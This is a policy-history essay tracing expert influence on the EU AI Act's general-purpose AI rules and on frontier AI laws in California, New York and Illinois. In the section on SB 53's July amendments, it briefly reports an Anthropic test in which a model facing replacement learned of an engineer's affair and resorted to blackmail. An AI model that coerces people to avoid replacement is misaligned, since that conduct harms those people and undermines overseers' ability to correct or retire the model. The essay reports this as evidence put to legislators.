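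In the spring of 2021, all three of Kingdon's streams favoured this design. Officials saw the problem as harm from particular uses, such as a biased hiring tool. They already had a solution in EU product-safety law, which puts most of the duties on whoever places a finished product on the market. There was little political conflict. Ministers confirmed their support for the general approach that October, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021). OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was already a year old, but few people outside the field had used it.

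Specialists raised the problem in the Commission's public consultation that August. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August. Risto Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Institute and others warned that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. Uuk is now the Institute's head of European policy, so his account of its foresight needs some independent support.

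On 10 August 2021, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, described a gap in the draft AI Act in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. If a company fine-tuned a general language model to make legal or healthcare decisions, the draft did not make clear whether that company or the model's original developer had to meet the requirements, which could let both avoid them. The researchers urged the Commission to settle the matter "before these systems become more dominant in the market".

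Their submission also contained early forms of two of the ideas that later became law. They proposed a European database of AI safety incidents, which officials could fill from reports the draft already required for high-risk systems. They also suggested that a public register might one day include the computing resources used to develop a system. Neither suggestion would have placed a duty on frontier developers, but both were available to legislators more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

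### The Council's first answers

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated the first legal text on general-purpose AI. Article 52a of that text made anyone who gave such a system a specific purpose, and sold it for that purpose, responsible for compliance. The accompanying recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, stated that the general system itself had no intended purpose within the meaning of the law. A small firm that adapted GPT-3 for hospitals would therefore have had all the compliance duties, and OpenAI would have had none for GPT-3 itself.

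Kutterer describes the Slovenian text as an explicit exclusion of general-purpose AI, which is closer to the wording than Uuk's description of it as an early hint that such AI might need its own treatment. The text resolved the uncertainty that Clarke and colleagues had complained about in the developers' favour.

The consultation replies may have helped to put the issue before the Council. The dates fit, since the article appeared three months after the replies. However, the Presidency reported that it had drafted its text from the written comments of 18 member states and from discussions among their officials, and it did not mention the consultation. Some of those officials may have read the replies, but without a document that shows it, there is no proof that the experts, who were early and right, opened a policy window.

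France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. Its May 2022 text deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c, which gave some of the high-risk duties to providers of general-purpose systems that companies could use for high-risk purposes (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022).

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), also from that May, offered its own drafts of Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. It went further than France by asking that every provider of a general-purpose system assess foreseeable misuse, meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and pass an outside conformity assessment before selling the system. It mainly argued that the small European firms building on these models could not bear the cost, because a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products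 and those firms could not inspect a model that an American company had trained.

The matching article numbers are weak evidence of influence, because the Institute knew that France was considering moving the provision to Article 4a. The Institute had a better claim to influence in Parliament. It reported that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had proposed a version of its definition of general-purpose AI in a draft committee opinion.

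The Institute later became well known for warnings about catastrophic risk, but in its 2022 articles it wrote about biased outputs, leaked personal data and the burden on small companies. It included a graph of the training compute of leading systems but did not propose a threshold. This was softening up in Kingdon's sense, and it relied on concerns that legislators already shared. The policy stream in 2022 therefore contained a worked-out proposal for who should be responsible for a general-purpose system, but none for what to do about unusually dangerous ones.

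Member states increasingly disagreed about how far to regulate general-purpose systems. The Czech Presidency, which followed the French one, avoided a clash by extending some high-risk requirements to these systems and leaving the details to a later Commission act. Kutterer points out that a developer could escape even these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. The Council adopted this position unanimously on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, after the Presidency had finished the text.

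### Parliament after ChatGPT

By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Council could not easily reopen a position that 27 governments had just agreed, but Parliament was behind schedule and had not yet voted, so it could still respond to ChatGPT in its text. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 as the first version of the law to take full account of systems like ChatGPT.

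Parliament's new Article 28b regulated foundation models, its term for models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The duties applied even if no one had built the model into a product or planned a high-risk use for it. Developers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to involve independent experts and document the risks that remained. Developers of generative models had to disclose that AI had produced the content, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

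The streams had changed considerably since the Council closed its position. In the problem stream, members of Parliament could see the technology on their own phones, and Italy's data-protection authority had blocked ChatGPT. In the policy stream, proposals from 2021 and 2022 were ready, and 57 organisations and individuals backed a brief against exempting the original developers, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*. In the political stream, parties argued over the new article, which the drafters had placed awkwardly in the chapter on high-risk uses, but a majority wanted the law to cover the models themselves.

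Parliament's duties applied to every foundation model, however weak. The idea of a special tier for the strongest ones was still to come.

### The decision window

The three institutions opened their trilogue on the day of Parliament's vote. They met again on 18 July and on 2 and 3 October 2023, and mostly dealt with easier matters. Parliament's last session before the June 2024 election ended on 25 April, and lawyers needed weeks to finish the wording after any political deal, so the negotiators had until about the end of 2023. If they missed that date, a new Parliament and a new Commission would take over the file.

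On 17 October Spain, which now held the presidency, sent governments a plan that it called a set of potential landing zones. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) divides general-purpose AI into three groups. Two of them would face red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| Group in the October plan | How a model or system would qualify | Main duties | What the final Act kept |
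|---|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Document the training, evaluate the model, let other firms test it | Documentation, but no evaluation duty |
| Very capable foundation models | Training compute above a level still to be set, or a decision by the new AI Office | Red-teaming by outside testers whom the AI Office had vetted; risk assessment; regular checks by independent auditors | The systemic-risk tier, without vetted testers or regular audits |
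| General-purpose systems used at scale | 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | Red-teaming by vetted testers; risk assessment | No separate group; user numbers help the Commission to designate models |

In the plan, the Presidency explained that nobody yet had tools to predict or measure the abilities of the strongest models, so researchers had identified proxies such as training compute. Kutterer traces the proposal to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. She adds that the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and his co-authors had offered 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold. Negotiators considered figures from 10^21 upwards before they chose 10^25. The Presidency's explicit reference to researchers' work is better evidence of their influence than a resemblance between texts.

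Other dates weaken some experts' claims to influence. The plan already suggested measuring a model's impact by the number of high-risk applications built on it, and requiring providers to declare which model they had used. The Stanford group's proposal of 1 December made the same suggestions, so it cannot have introduced them.

The October plan contained no duty to report serious incidents involving models, but the Presidency's draft of 28 November added one. The Act's text had included such a duty for high-risk systems since 2021, so the drafters could have copied it from there, though no published document explains who suggested the addition.

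By late October the Presidency and Parliament both supported tiers. On 10 November the talks broke down because France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. They published a joint paper that called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a hostile account on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, attributes their position to pressure from Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, start-ups that developed such models. Governments that hoped for a European rival to OpenAI also had their own reasons to take the companies' objections seriously.

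France, Germany and Italy needed only one ally to block a law in the Council, where a blocking minority requires at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three represent about 47%. But blocking the chapter on models could have caused the whole Act to fail just before the elections, and none of them wanted that. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure".

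That day the Presidency sent governments a compromise. In decision-window terms, it acted as a political entrepreneur by putting together a package that enough governments could accept. According to the Council of the EU's note, the text merged the Council's article on general-purpose systems with Parliament's article on foundation models and contained "only very limited obligations". France, Germany and Italy got their codes, now called codes of practice, but only as a way for companies to show that they met binding duties. The Presidency also asked governments whether they would accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, which would have suited Mistral. It warned them that it would probably have to make concessions to Parliament on the Commission's power to update the rules.

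The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. The negotiators had settled the rules on models by the time they suspended the talks at 1 p.m. on Thursday, after 22 hours. They resumed on Friday morning and finished shortly before midnight. The Brussels news service Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on models, while the Council had the advantage on Friday, when the talks covered police use of facial recognition and national security. This sequence is consistent with a trade between Parliament and the Council, but Agence Europe does not report one.

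Kutterer gives a more exact description of the result, in which the substance came largely from Parliament and the structure from the Council. The negotiators borrowed the idea of heavier duties for the biggest players from the Digital Services Act, and the provider's right to contest its classification from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. This helped them move fast because they already knew how the mechanisms worked, and their colleagues had voted for those mechanisms a year earlier.

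Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August.

### Did ChatGPT open the window?

Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's lead drafter, thinks ChatGPT seriously damaged the Act. He told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025 that the Council had been a week from finishing its text when ChatGPT appeared. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". In this account, legislators added a new section to a nearly finished law because their mandates were about to expire and they all wanted to show voters that they had acted.

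Uuk disagrees. He writes that the gap was known from 2021 and that ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore". He regards the change to the Act as a success because the institutions adapted the law while still negotiating it.

Both men have a stake in the story. Uuk helped shape the rules he defends, and his employer published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Silicon Continent, a blog critical of the Act, cites that letter in its account of the rush. Mazzini designed the original proposal, which others then altered. He worked on technology policy at the Commission for seven years and is now a research associate at the MIT Media Lab, according to EY's *Gabriele Mazzini*. The podcast SHIFT's *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2025) reports that he quit his job over concerns about the Act's implementation and its effect on competitiveness. He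 would now like to stop the law or change it substantially, and he doubts whether governments should regulate AI as a technology at all.

The documents support Uuk's account of the agenda, because general-purpose AI had been in the Council's drafts since November 2021. Mazzini's (2025) talk slides make the subject look newer than it was, because they list the regulation of foundation models among Parliament's changes and omit general-purpose AI from the Council's.

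Every Council text before ChatGPT tied the duties for general-purpose models to high-risk uses. Binding duties based on a model's own abilities appeared only afterwards, first in Parliament's text and then in the tier for systemic risk. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably have kept something close to the Council's position of December 2022, with a few duties for the Commission to define later and a simple exemption for any developer that forbade high-risk uses. Officials said at the time that the new products had changed their minds. On the night of the deal, Breton, the commissioner responsible, said that large models had gained prominence, that consumer applications had quickly acquired "a vast user base", and that legislators had adjusted the proposal in response (Breton, 2023, *The European AI Act is here!*).

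ChatGPT opened a window for regulating models within a negotiation that already covered general-purpose systems. The proposals that experts made in 2021 and 2022 had circulated for more than a year without producing a duty on any model, as the standard theory would predict. The experts still benefited from having made the subject familiar, because by 2023 nobody had to explain to the negotiators why a law about uses might miss a general-purpose model.

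Mazzini's complaint about time pressure is also well founded. The compute threshold had no number on 17 October, had one by 28 November, and had changed tenfold by 6 December. The negotiators then settled the whole chapter overnight. Seven weeks was probably too short to test the rules properly, and the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, which Kutterer calls tautological, look rushed.

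The influence of apocalyptic scenarios is harder to judge. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke of a risk of extinction in her State of the Union address in September 2023, and the December recitals mention loss of human control. But the October plan gave more ordinary examples of systemic risk, such as dangers to public health and mass disinformation. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of EU policy documents and media articles around the release of ChatGPT and the passage of the Act, found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power, education and risks at scale. Fear of extinction probably helped to get politicians' attention, but most of the duties do not depend on it.

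The Institute may have influenced one smaller change, in the Act's terminology. Gstrein and colleagues note that Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, had recommended treating foundation models and generative systems as kinds of general-purpose AI. The final Act dropped the other two terms and kept only "general-purpose AI". However, the Council had used that term since 2021, so the negotiators could have chosen it without the Institute's influence.

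### The rules the Act left unfinished

The Act leaves most of the method for evaluating models open. Standards bodies were expected to need up to three years to write technical standards, so the AI Office organised the drafting of a Code of Practice for use in the meantime. Experts could therefore still influence the method after the political window had closed. Only the three EU institutions take part in a trilogue, but nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in the Code, and independent chairs wrote the drafts. The drafters included specialists such as Bengio and Anderljung, who had spent 2023 trying to persuade legislators.

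Torchio and Goodger (2025) follow the Code through four versions in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They thank experts from the Future of Life Institute for contributions and generally favour stricter rules.

The list of risks caused the longest argument. The first draft named six systemic risks. The second divided them into a main group, such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", such as threats to fundamental rights and public security. Critics objected that this made it optional to assess large-scale discrimination. The third draft gave the second group a longer and even weaker title, and the objections grew. The final version of 10 July 2025 removed the two lists. Torchio and Goodger welcome the change, but some of the hierarchy survived, because every signatory must assess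 the four risks that the Code specifies, while each company analyses for itself whether other dangers, such as harm to users' mental health, are systemic. Safety researchers had worked on at least three of the four for years, which gave them an advantage over groups concerned with discrimination.

The final version dropped the whistleblower protection that experts had wanted, although it kept outside evaluation of models, with exceptions. Companies threatened not to sign, and the Trump administration pressed the EU to abandon the exercise. Torchio and Goodger also report complaints from experts in the working groups that the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft, and from campaigners that industry had privileged access. Changes made in those last months are therefore the hardest to attribute.

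More than twenty companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. For xAI at least, the duties that came from safety research were easier to accept than the others. The AI Office promised signatories a more lenient first year.

Experts can also influence how the Act is applied through its scientific panel. The Commission has appointed 60 independent specialists to the panel, and they are not allowed to have ties to AI providers. They advise on evaluation methods, and their alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. Researchers who identify a dangerous model no longer need to wait for a crisis or an election to get an official response.

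The Act also provides for an advisory forum where civil-society groups would sit beside companies, but the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the forum still did not exist in spring 2026, seven months after the call for members had closed. Thirty-five organisations and researchers protested against the delay, which left consumer and human-rights groups without a formal channel while the Commission was reopening parts of the law.

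### The AI Omnibus and the start of enforcement

The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that the institutions negotiated in 2026, mainly concerns other parts of the Act. Its chief purpose was to delay the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Governments' priorities had shifted again, this time to competitiveness, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. Negotiators failed to agree at a trilogue in the spring because Parliament's centre-right and the German government wanted machinery and medical devices to follow sectoral laws instead of the AI Act.

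The main issue for general-purpose AI was supervision. Many companies build products on their own models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises the models, so both could end up examining the same product. The negotiating mandate that the Council of the EU (2026) revised in April divides responsibility between them when one company develops both the model and the system. The Presidency listed this among five topics on which it needed more flexibility from governments. Another was a six-month transition for companies that must add machine-readable marks to the output of existing generative systems.

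None of the five topics concerned the compute threshold, the evaluations or the incident reports. In July Uuk still described the same duties for general-purpose models and the same start date for enforcement. The part of the Act that negotiators had written fastest changed less than the part the Commission had prepared for years. One reason may be that few companies bear the heaviest duties for general-purpose models, and most of them had already signed the Code.

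That spring, before enforcement began, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model because it feared the model could exploit software vulnerabilities. The company briefed the Commission on the technical details and, as a signatory of the Code, was already in regular contact with the AI Office. Britain had no comparable law, but its AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model's cyber abilities within six days. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain concluded that Europe should combine its legal powers with British technical skill.

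Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, order the provider to reduce its risks, remove it from the market and impose fines. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in July, only some of whom work on safety. The British institute had 250 employees a year earlier. In October 2023 the Presidency suggested paying for extra staff with a levy on the developers of the strongest models, but the Act contains no such levy. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

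## California, New York and Illinois: a veto, a second attempt and its copies

Four weeks after the AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that was stricter in several ways. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much narrower bill by the same senator, and New York and Illinois soon adopted laws with largely the same text. Researchers and safety advocates contributed to both California bills. Their influence on SB 53 is easier to trace because legislative committee staff recorded the reasons for most of its changes.

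### SB 1047 and its opponents

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill had three outside sponsors, which in California are organisations that help to draft and promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that in 2023 persuaded several hundred experts and company heads to sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Encode Justice is a youth group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic policy.

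The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised SB 1047 in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to adopt safety protocols, protect the model against theft and be able to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", the bill's term for disasters such as mass casualties, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance, using standards set by a new Board of Frontier Models. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to check whether their customers meant to train a covered model.

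If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty would have exceeded $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

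Wiener made his largest concessions in August 2024. He replaced a planned regulatory division with the smaller Board, removed criminal liability for false statements to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a disaster, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause one. Critics had thought nobody could honestly give that assurance. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July. After Wiener made them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped just short of endorsing it.

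The other large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, were not satisfied and opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Many critics worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. They argued that a developer cannot shut down copies it does not control and might be liable for what strangers did with them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published an article in August arguing that the bill would harm academic research and small companies. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it.

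Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's models, supported the bill. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, and Elon Musk, who owns a company that the bill might have covered. They mainly argued that the companies had already promised to test their models for catastrophic risks, so a law would only hold them to that promise.

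### The veto

Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller and more specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

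In his veto message, Newsom nevertheless accepted the bill's main premise. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. But he insisted that any rules be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

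In Kingdon's terms, the bill's sponsors had joined a problem, the experts' warnings about catastrophe, to a proposal that resembled the companies' own safety frameworks, but they had not secured the politics stream. Both houses passed the bill comfortably, but the sponsors also needed the support of the governor, who could veto it. Newsom faced opposition from most of a major California industry and from senior members of his own party, and Anthropic's lukewarm letter gave him little political support for signing.

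Newsom's signing of SB 53 is good evidence that politics mattered more than his stated objections to SB 1047. Both of the reasons he gave for his 2024 veto also applied to SB 53, which covers only very large models and does not distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses. Like SB 1047, it also reserves its main duties for large companies. However, a crude threshold is easier to accept when it triggers a duty to publish documents than when it triggers a ban on release, and by 2025 Newsom had the evidence he had asked for. The lighter duties also weakened the opposition, and it is hard to tell whether that or the more acceptable threshold mattered more.

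The veto opened the next window. Newsom had publicly committed himself to "proactive guardrails", which would have made a second refusal awkward, and he asked a group of experts to advise the state on what these should be. This fits Øvald's version of the framework, because the veto came with a commitment to act but did not settle what the action would be. The sponsors of SB 1047 can therefore claim to have opened the 2025 window even though Newsom vetoed their bill, since he would have had no reason to explain himself if it had died in committee.

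### The working group and its report

Newsom chose three people to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, the critic of SB 1047, who co-directs a Stanford institute on AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the state's supreme court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who runs Berkeley's college of computing. Li's presence made it harder for opponents of SB 1047 to dismiss the group's work. Researchers from the three institutions did most of that work, with Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie as lead writers. None of them listed an AI company as an affiliation, although Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, according to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others.

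The group ran no experiments of its own. It drew on published research, especially an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio had led, and compared AI with three older cases:

- **Internet security.** In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and infected 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Engineers had known of the weaknesses for years, but early design choices had made them hard to fix.
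- **Tobacco.** Companies had their own research showing that smoking was harmful and publicly cast doubt on the same conclusion. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on packets.
- **Energy.** From the 1960s to the 1980s oil companies predicted global warming with some accuracy, while telling the public that the science was uncertain.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded from these cases that governments should act early, require companies to disclose what they know, and let outsiders check it. They used Kingdon's vocabulary, warning that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Some readers of the draft objected that AI companies already publish safety reports, unlike the tobacco and oil companies of the past. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but the group's case for outside checks does not depend on companies acting in bad faith, because an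 honest company can still miss a danger in its model that others would notice.

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025. Two dozen outside experts reviewed it, including Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who had both proposed mandatory evaluations in 2023. More than 60 people and organisations commented through an online form, and universities, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the replies. The group promised not to attribute comments to individuals, so nobody can trace a change to a particular submission. It did list the changes it had made, such as arguing more strongly against using compute as the only threshold, explaining why incident reporting should begin with a narrow definition, and adding new evidence of risk.

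Much of that new evidence came from the companies. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The group also cited Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In an independent test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The tests that companies had adopted voluntarily in 2023 became indicators in the problem stream, and they met Newsom's demand for empirical evidence better than the forecasts available in 2024.

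The final report, published on 17 June 2025, summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The state would trust developers to understand their own technology and design their own safety practices, and would verify their claims through published documents, outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports. The group found a large gap in public information. An index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in use.

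The group also documented that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and that researchers who find flaws can lose their accounts or face legal action. The report therefore favoured a legal safe harbour for independent evaluators, like the protection cybersecurity testers have. It took no position on any bill and did not recommend compulsory audits, a ban on unsafe releases or a scale of fines.

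### What survived from SB 1047

When the report appeared, the Senate had already passed Wiener's SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 as an uncontroversial bill to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Both ideas came from SB 1047. Three weeks after the report, Wiener added rules for frontier developers to SB 53, so he did not have to start again with a new bill. The table follows the main provisions through that summer.

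| Provision | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | Working group report, June 2025 | SB 53 with the committee's July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Outside auditor checks compliance | Supports third-party evaluation; no mandate | Yearly independent audits from 2030 | None; developers describe any use of third parties |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the system down | Not among its principles | Developer must disclose whether it can | No provision |
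| Liability | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages and court orders | No penalties proposed; argues that openness can reduce lawsuits | Penalties in tiers, up to $10 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Published framework | Safety protocol before training; redacted copy public | Companies should disclose risks, safeguards and tests | Detailed protocol with capability thresholds | Shorter framework, for large developers only |
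| Incident reports | Includes events that raise the risk without causing harm | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users; narrow at first | Includes theft of weights without injury | Mostly incidents that have caused harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees may report violations to the state | Protection should reach beyond breaches of the law | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

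The table omits the Board of Frontier Models and the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks because Wiener never put them into SB 53.

*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) explains the July amendments one by one. John Bennett worked for the Assembly's privacy committee, whose approval Wiener needed for the expanded bill. The analysis credits the working group for the duty to publish capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must act. The group's report had quoted OpenAI and Google on how close their models were to such levels, and Bennett reasoned that outside experts could test a model against a published threshold. The analysis also cites the report for the attorney general's yearly public summary of incidents.

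For audits, the analysis provides evidence of the report's influence that the dates alone could not. Bennett wrote that the committee was implementing the group's recommendations on third-party assessment, and compared a developer without an auditor to a student marking their own exam. However, the report had asked for more outside evaluation but had not recommended a compulsory yearly audit. Bennett also cited the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed, and the auditing duty in SB 1047. The report gave the committee an authoritative reason to restore an older proposal.

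Other July changes had different sources. New York's shorter deadline prompted the committee to require faster reports of imminent dangers. The duty to disclose whether a developer could shut down its model was carried over from SB 1047. Bennett justified the new revenue test, then $100 million, by citing the report's doubts about compute, but the figure came from a proposal by Anthropic. However, the report had warned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

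Bennett's analysis also briefly described safety research for legislators. In an MIT exercise, students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In an Anthropic test, a model learned from fictional messages that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail. The July text stated that the model had blackmailed the engineer, but the September text changed this to "indicated an intent" to do so. Staff evidently considered how strongly they could present the evidence, which had to persuade legislators who were not specialists.

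### The September concessions

Wiener's final amendments were published late in the week before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection met on 11 September, with the session about to end. The committee listed them as changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, ended protection for contractors who report dangers, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Developers would also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, instead of publishing their assessments.

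Some of these changes went against the report as well as SB 1047. The committee noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The working group had also urged policymakers to make thresholds easy to update. The July version let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the final version instead required the Department of Technology to advise the legislature on changes. The opponents had more support from the working group on incident reports, since it had advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms.

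Industry groups took different positions on the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which represents technology executives, jointly opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They quoted the report's warning about company size and complained that a revenue test would miss small developers with dangerous models. Yet the September amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which would exempt more companies from the main duties. The committee did not say who had asked for the change. The trade groups also wanted weaker whistleblower rules and at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright.

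Anthropic endorsed SB 53, telling the committee that the bill relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. The company already published a safety framework and test results, so the new duties would cost it little and would stop rivals from saving money by abandoning theirs. This interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it helps explain which duties survived, because leading companies have much less reason to oppose a law that requires what they already do.

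Wiener had also assembled a broader coalition. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors, and the Secure AI Project, a safety advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. More than fifty organisations registered support, including unions, parents' groups, privacy campaigners and the University of California, which CalCompute was likely to become part of. In the terms of the decision window, CalCompute belonged to a package deal, giving people with little interest in catastrophic risk a reason to vote for the bill.

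The legislature passed the bill days later. The report most strongly influenced the bill's existence and general design, since the committee's analysis stated that SB 53 sought to carry out the report's recommendations. It had the least influence on provisions that would have let outsiders check a company's work. Those depended on what Wiener needed to win a majority and the governor's signature.

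### New York's bill goes both ways

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat with a degree in computer science, proposed New York's RAISE Act early in 2025. The legislature passed it that June, before SB 53 contained any rules for developers. The original bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute, required a safety protocol, and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, matched what SB 1047 would have imposed on a model costing $100 million.

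New York's final law requires no yearly audit, but accounts of the bill's audit requirement disagree. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes a requirement that New York passed and then quietly removed after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audits in New York's law. Different prints of the bill probably account for much of the confusion, since Carson and the California committee both linked to print A, while legislators voted on a later print, B. Davis Wright Tremaine's account that legislators dropped the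 audits before the vote fits that explanation.

Governor Kathy Hochul held the bill for six months. By the time she had to decide, California had enacted SB 53, and technology companies could argue that New York should not impose different rules. In December 2025 she signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed changes in its next session, as New York governors often do. The amended act, S.8828, adopted most of California's definitions and its framework, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, and dropped the ban on unsafe releases. It also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

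Despite his losses, Bores kept New York's shorter deadline for incident reports and gained a new office to receive them, whereas California had given that work to an emergency agency with other duties. By the end of 2025 each law contained something from the other. Bennett had earlier used New York's deadline to argue for faster reporting in California.

The second window in New York was narrower than the first. In June, Bores could offer the legislature a strict bill because no other state had a frontier law. By December, California, another large Democratic state, had adopted an alternative that Anthropic supported. Signing a near copy let Hochul act on AI safety without imposing a new standard on companies. In the framework's terms, California had supplied the policy stream with a proposal that had proved politically safe.

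### Why Illinois accepted audits

Illinois passed SB 315 on 27 May 2026, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework in Search of a* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Its sponsors were Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats. Didech already had a bill with yearly third-party audits in the first half of 2025. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned that bill and an early version of Bores's bill in their report, before SB 53 had any audit clause. The audits in SB 315 also resemble the clause that California had dropped eight months earlier. All three states considered yearly audits in 2025, but only Illinois enacted them.

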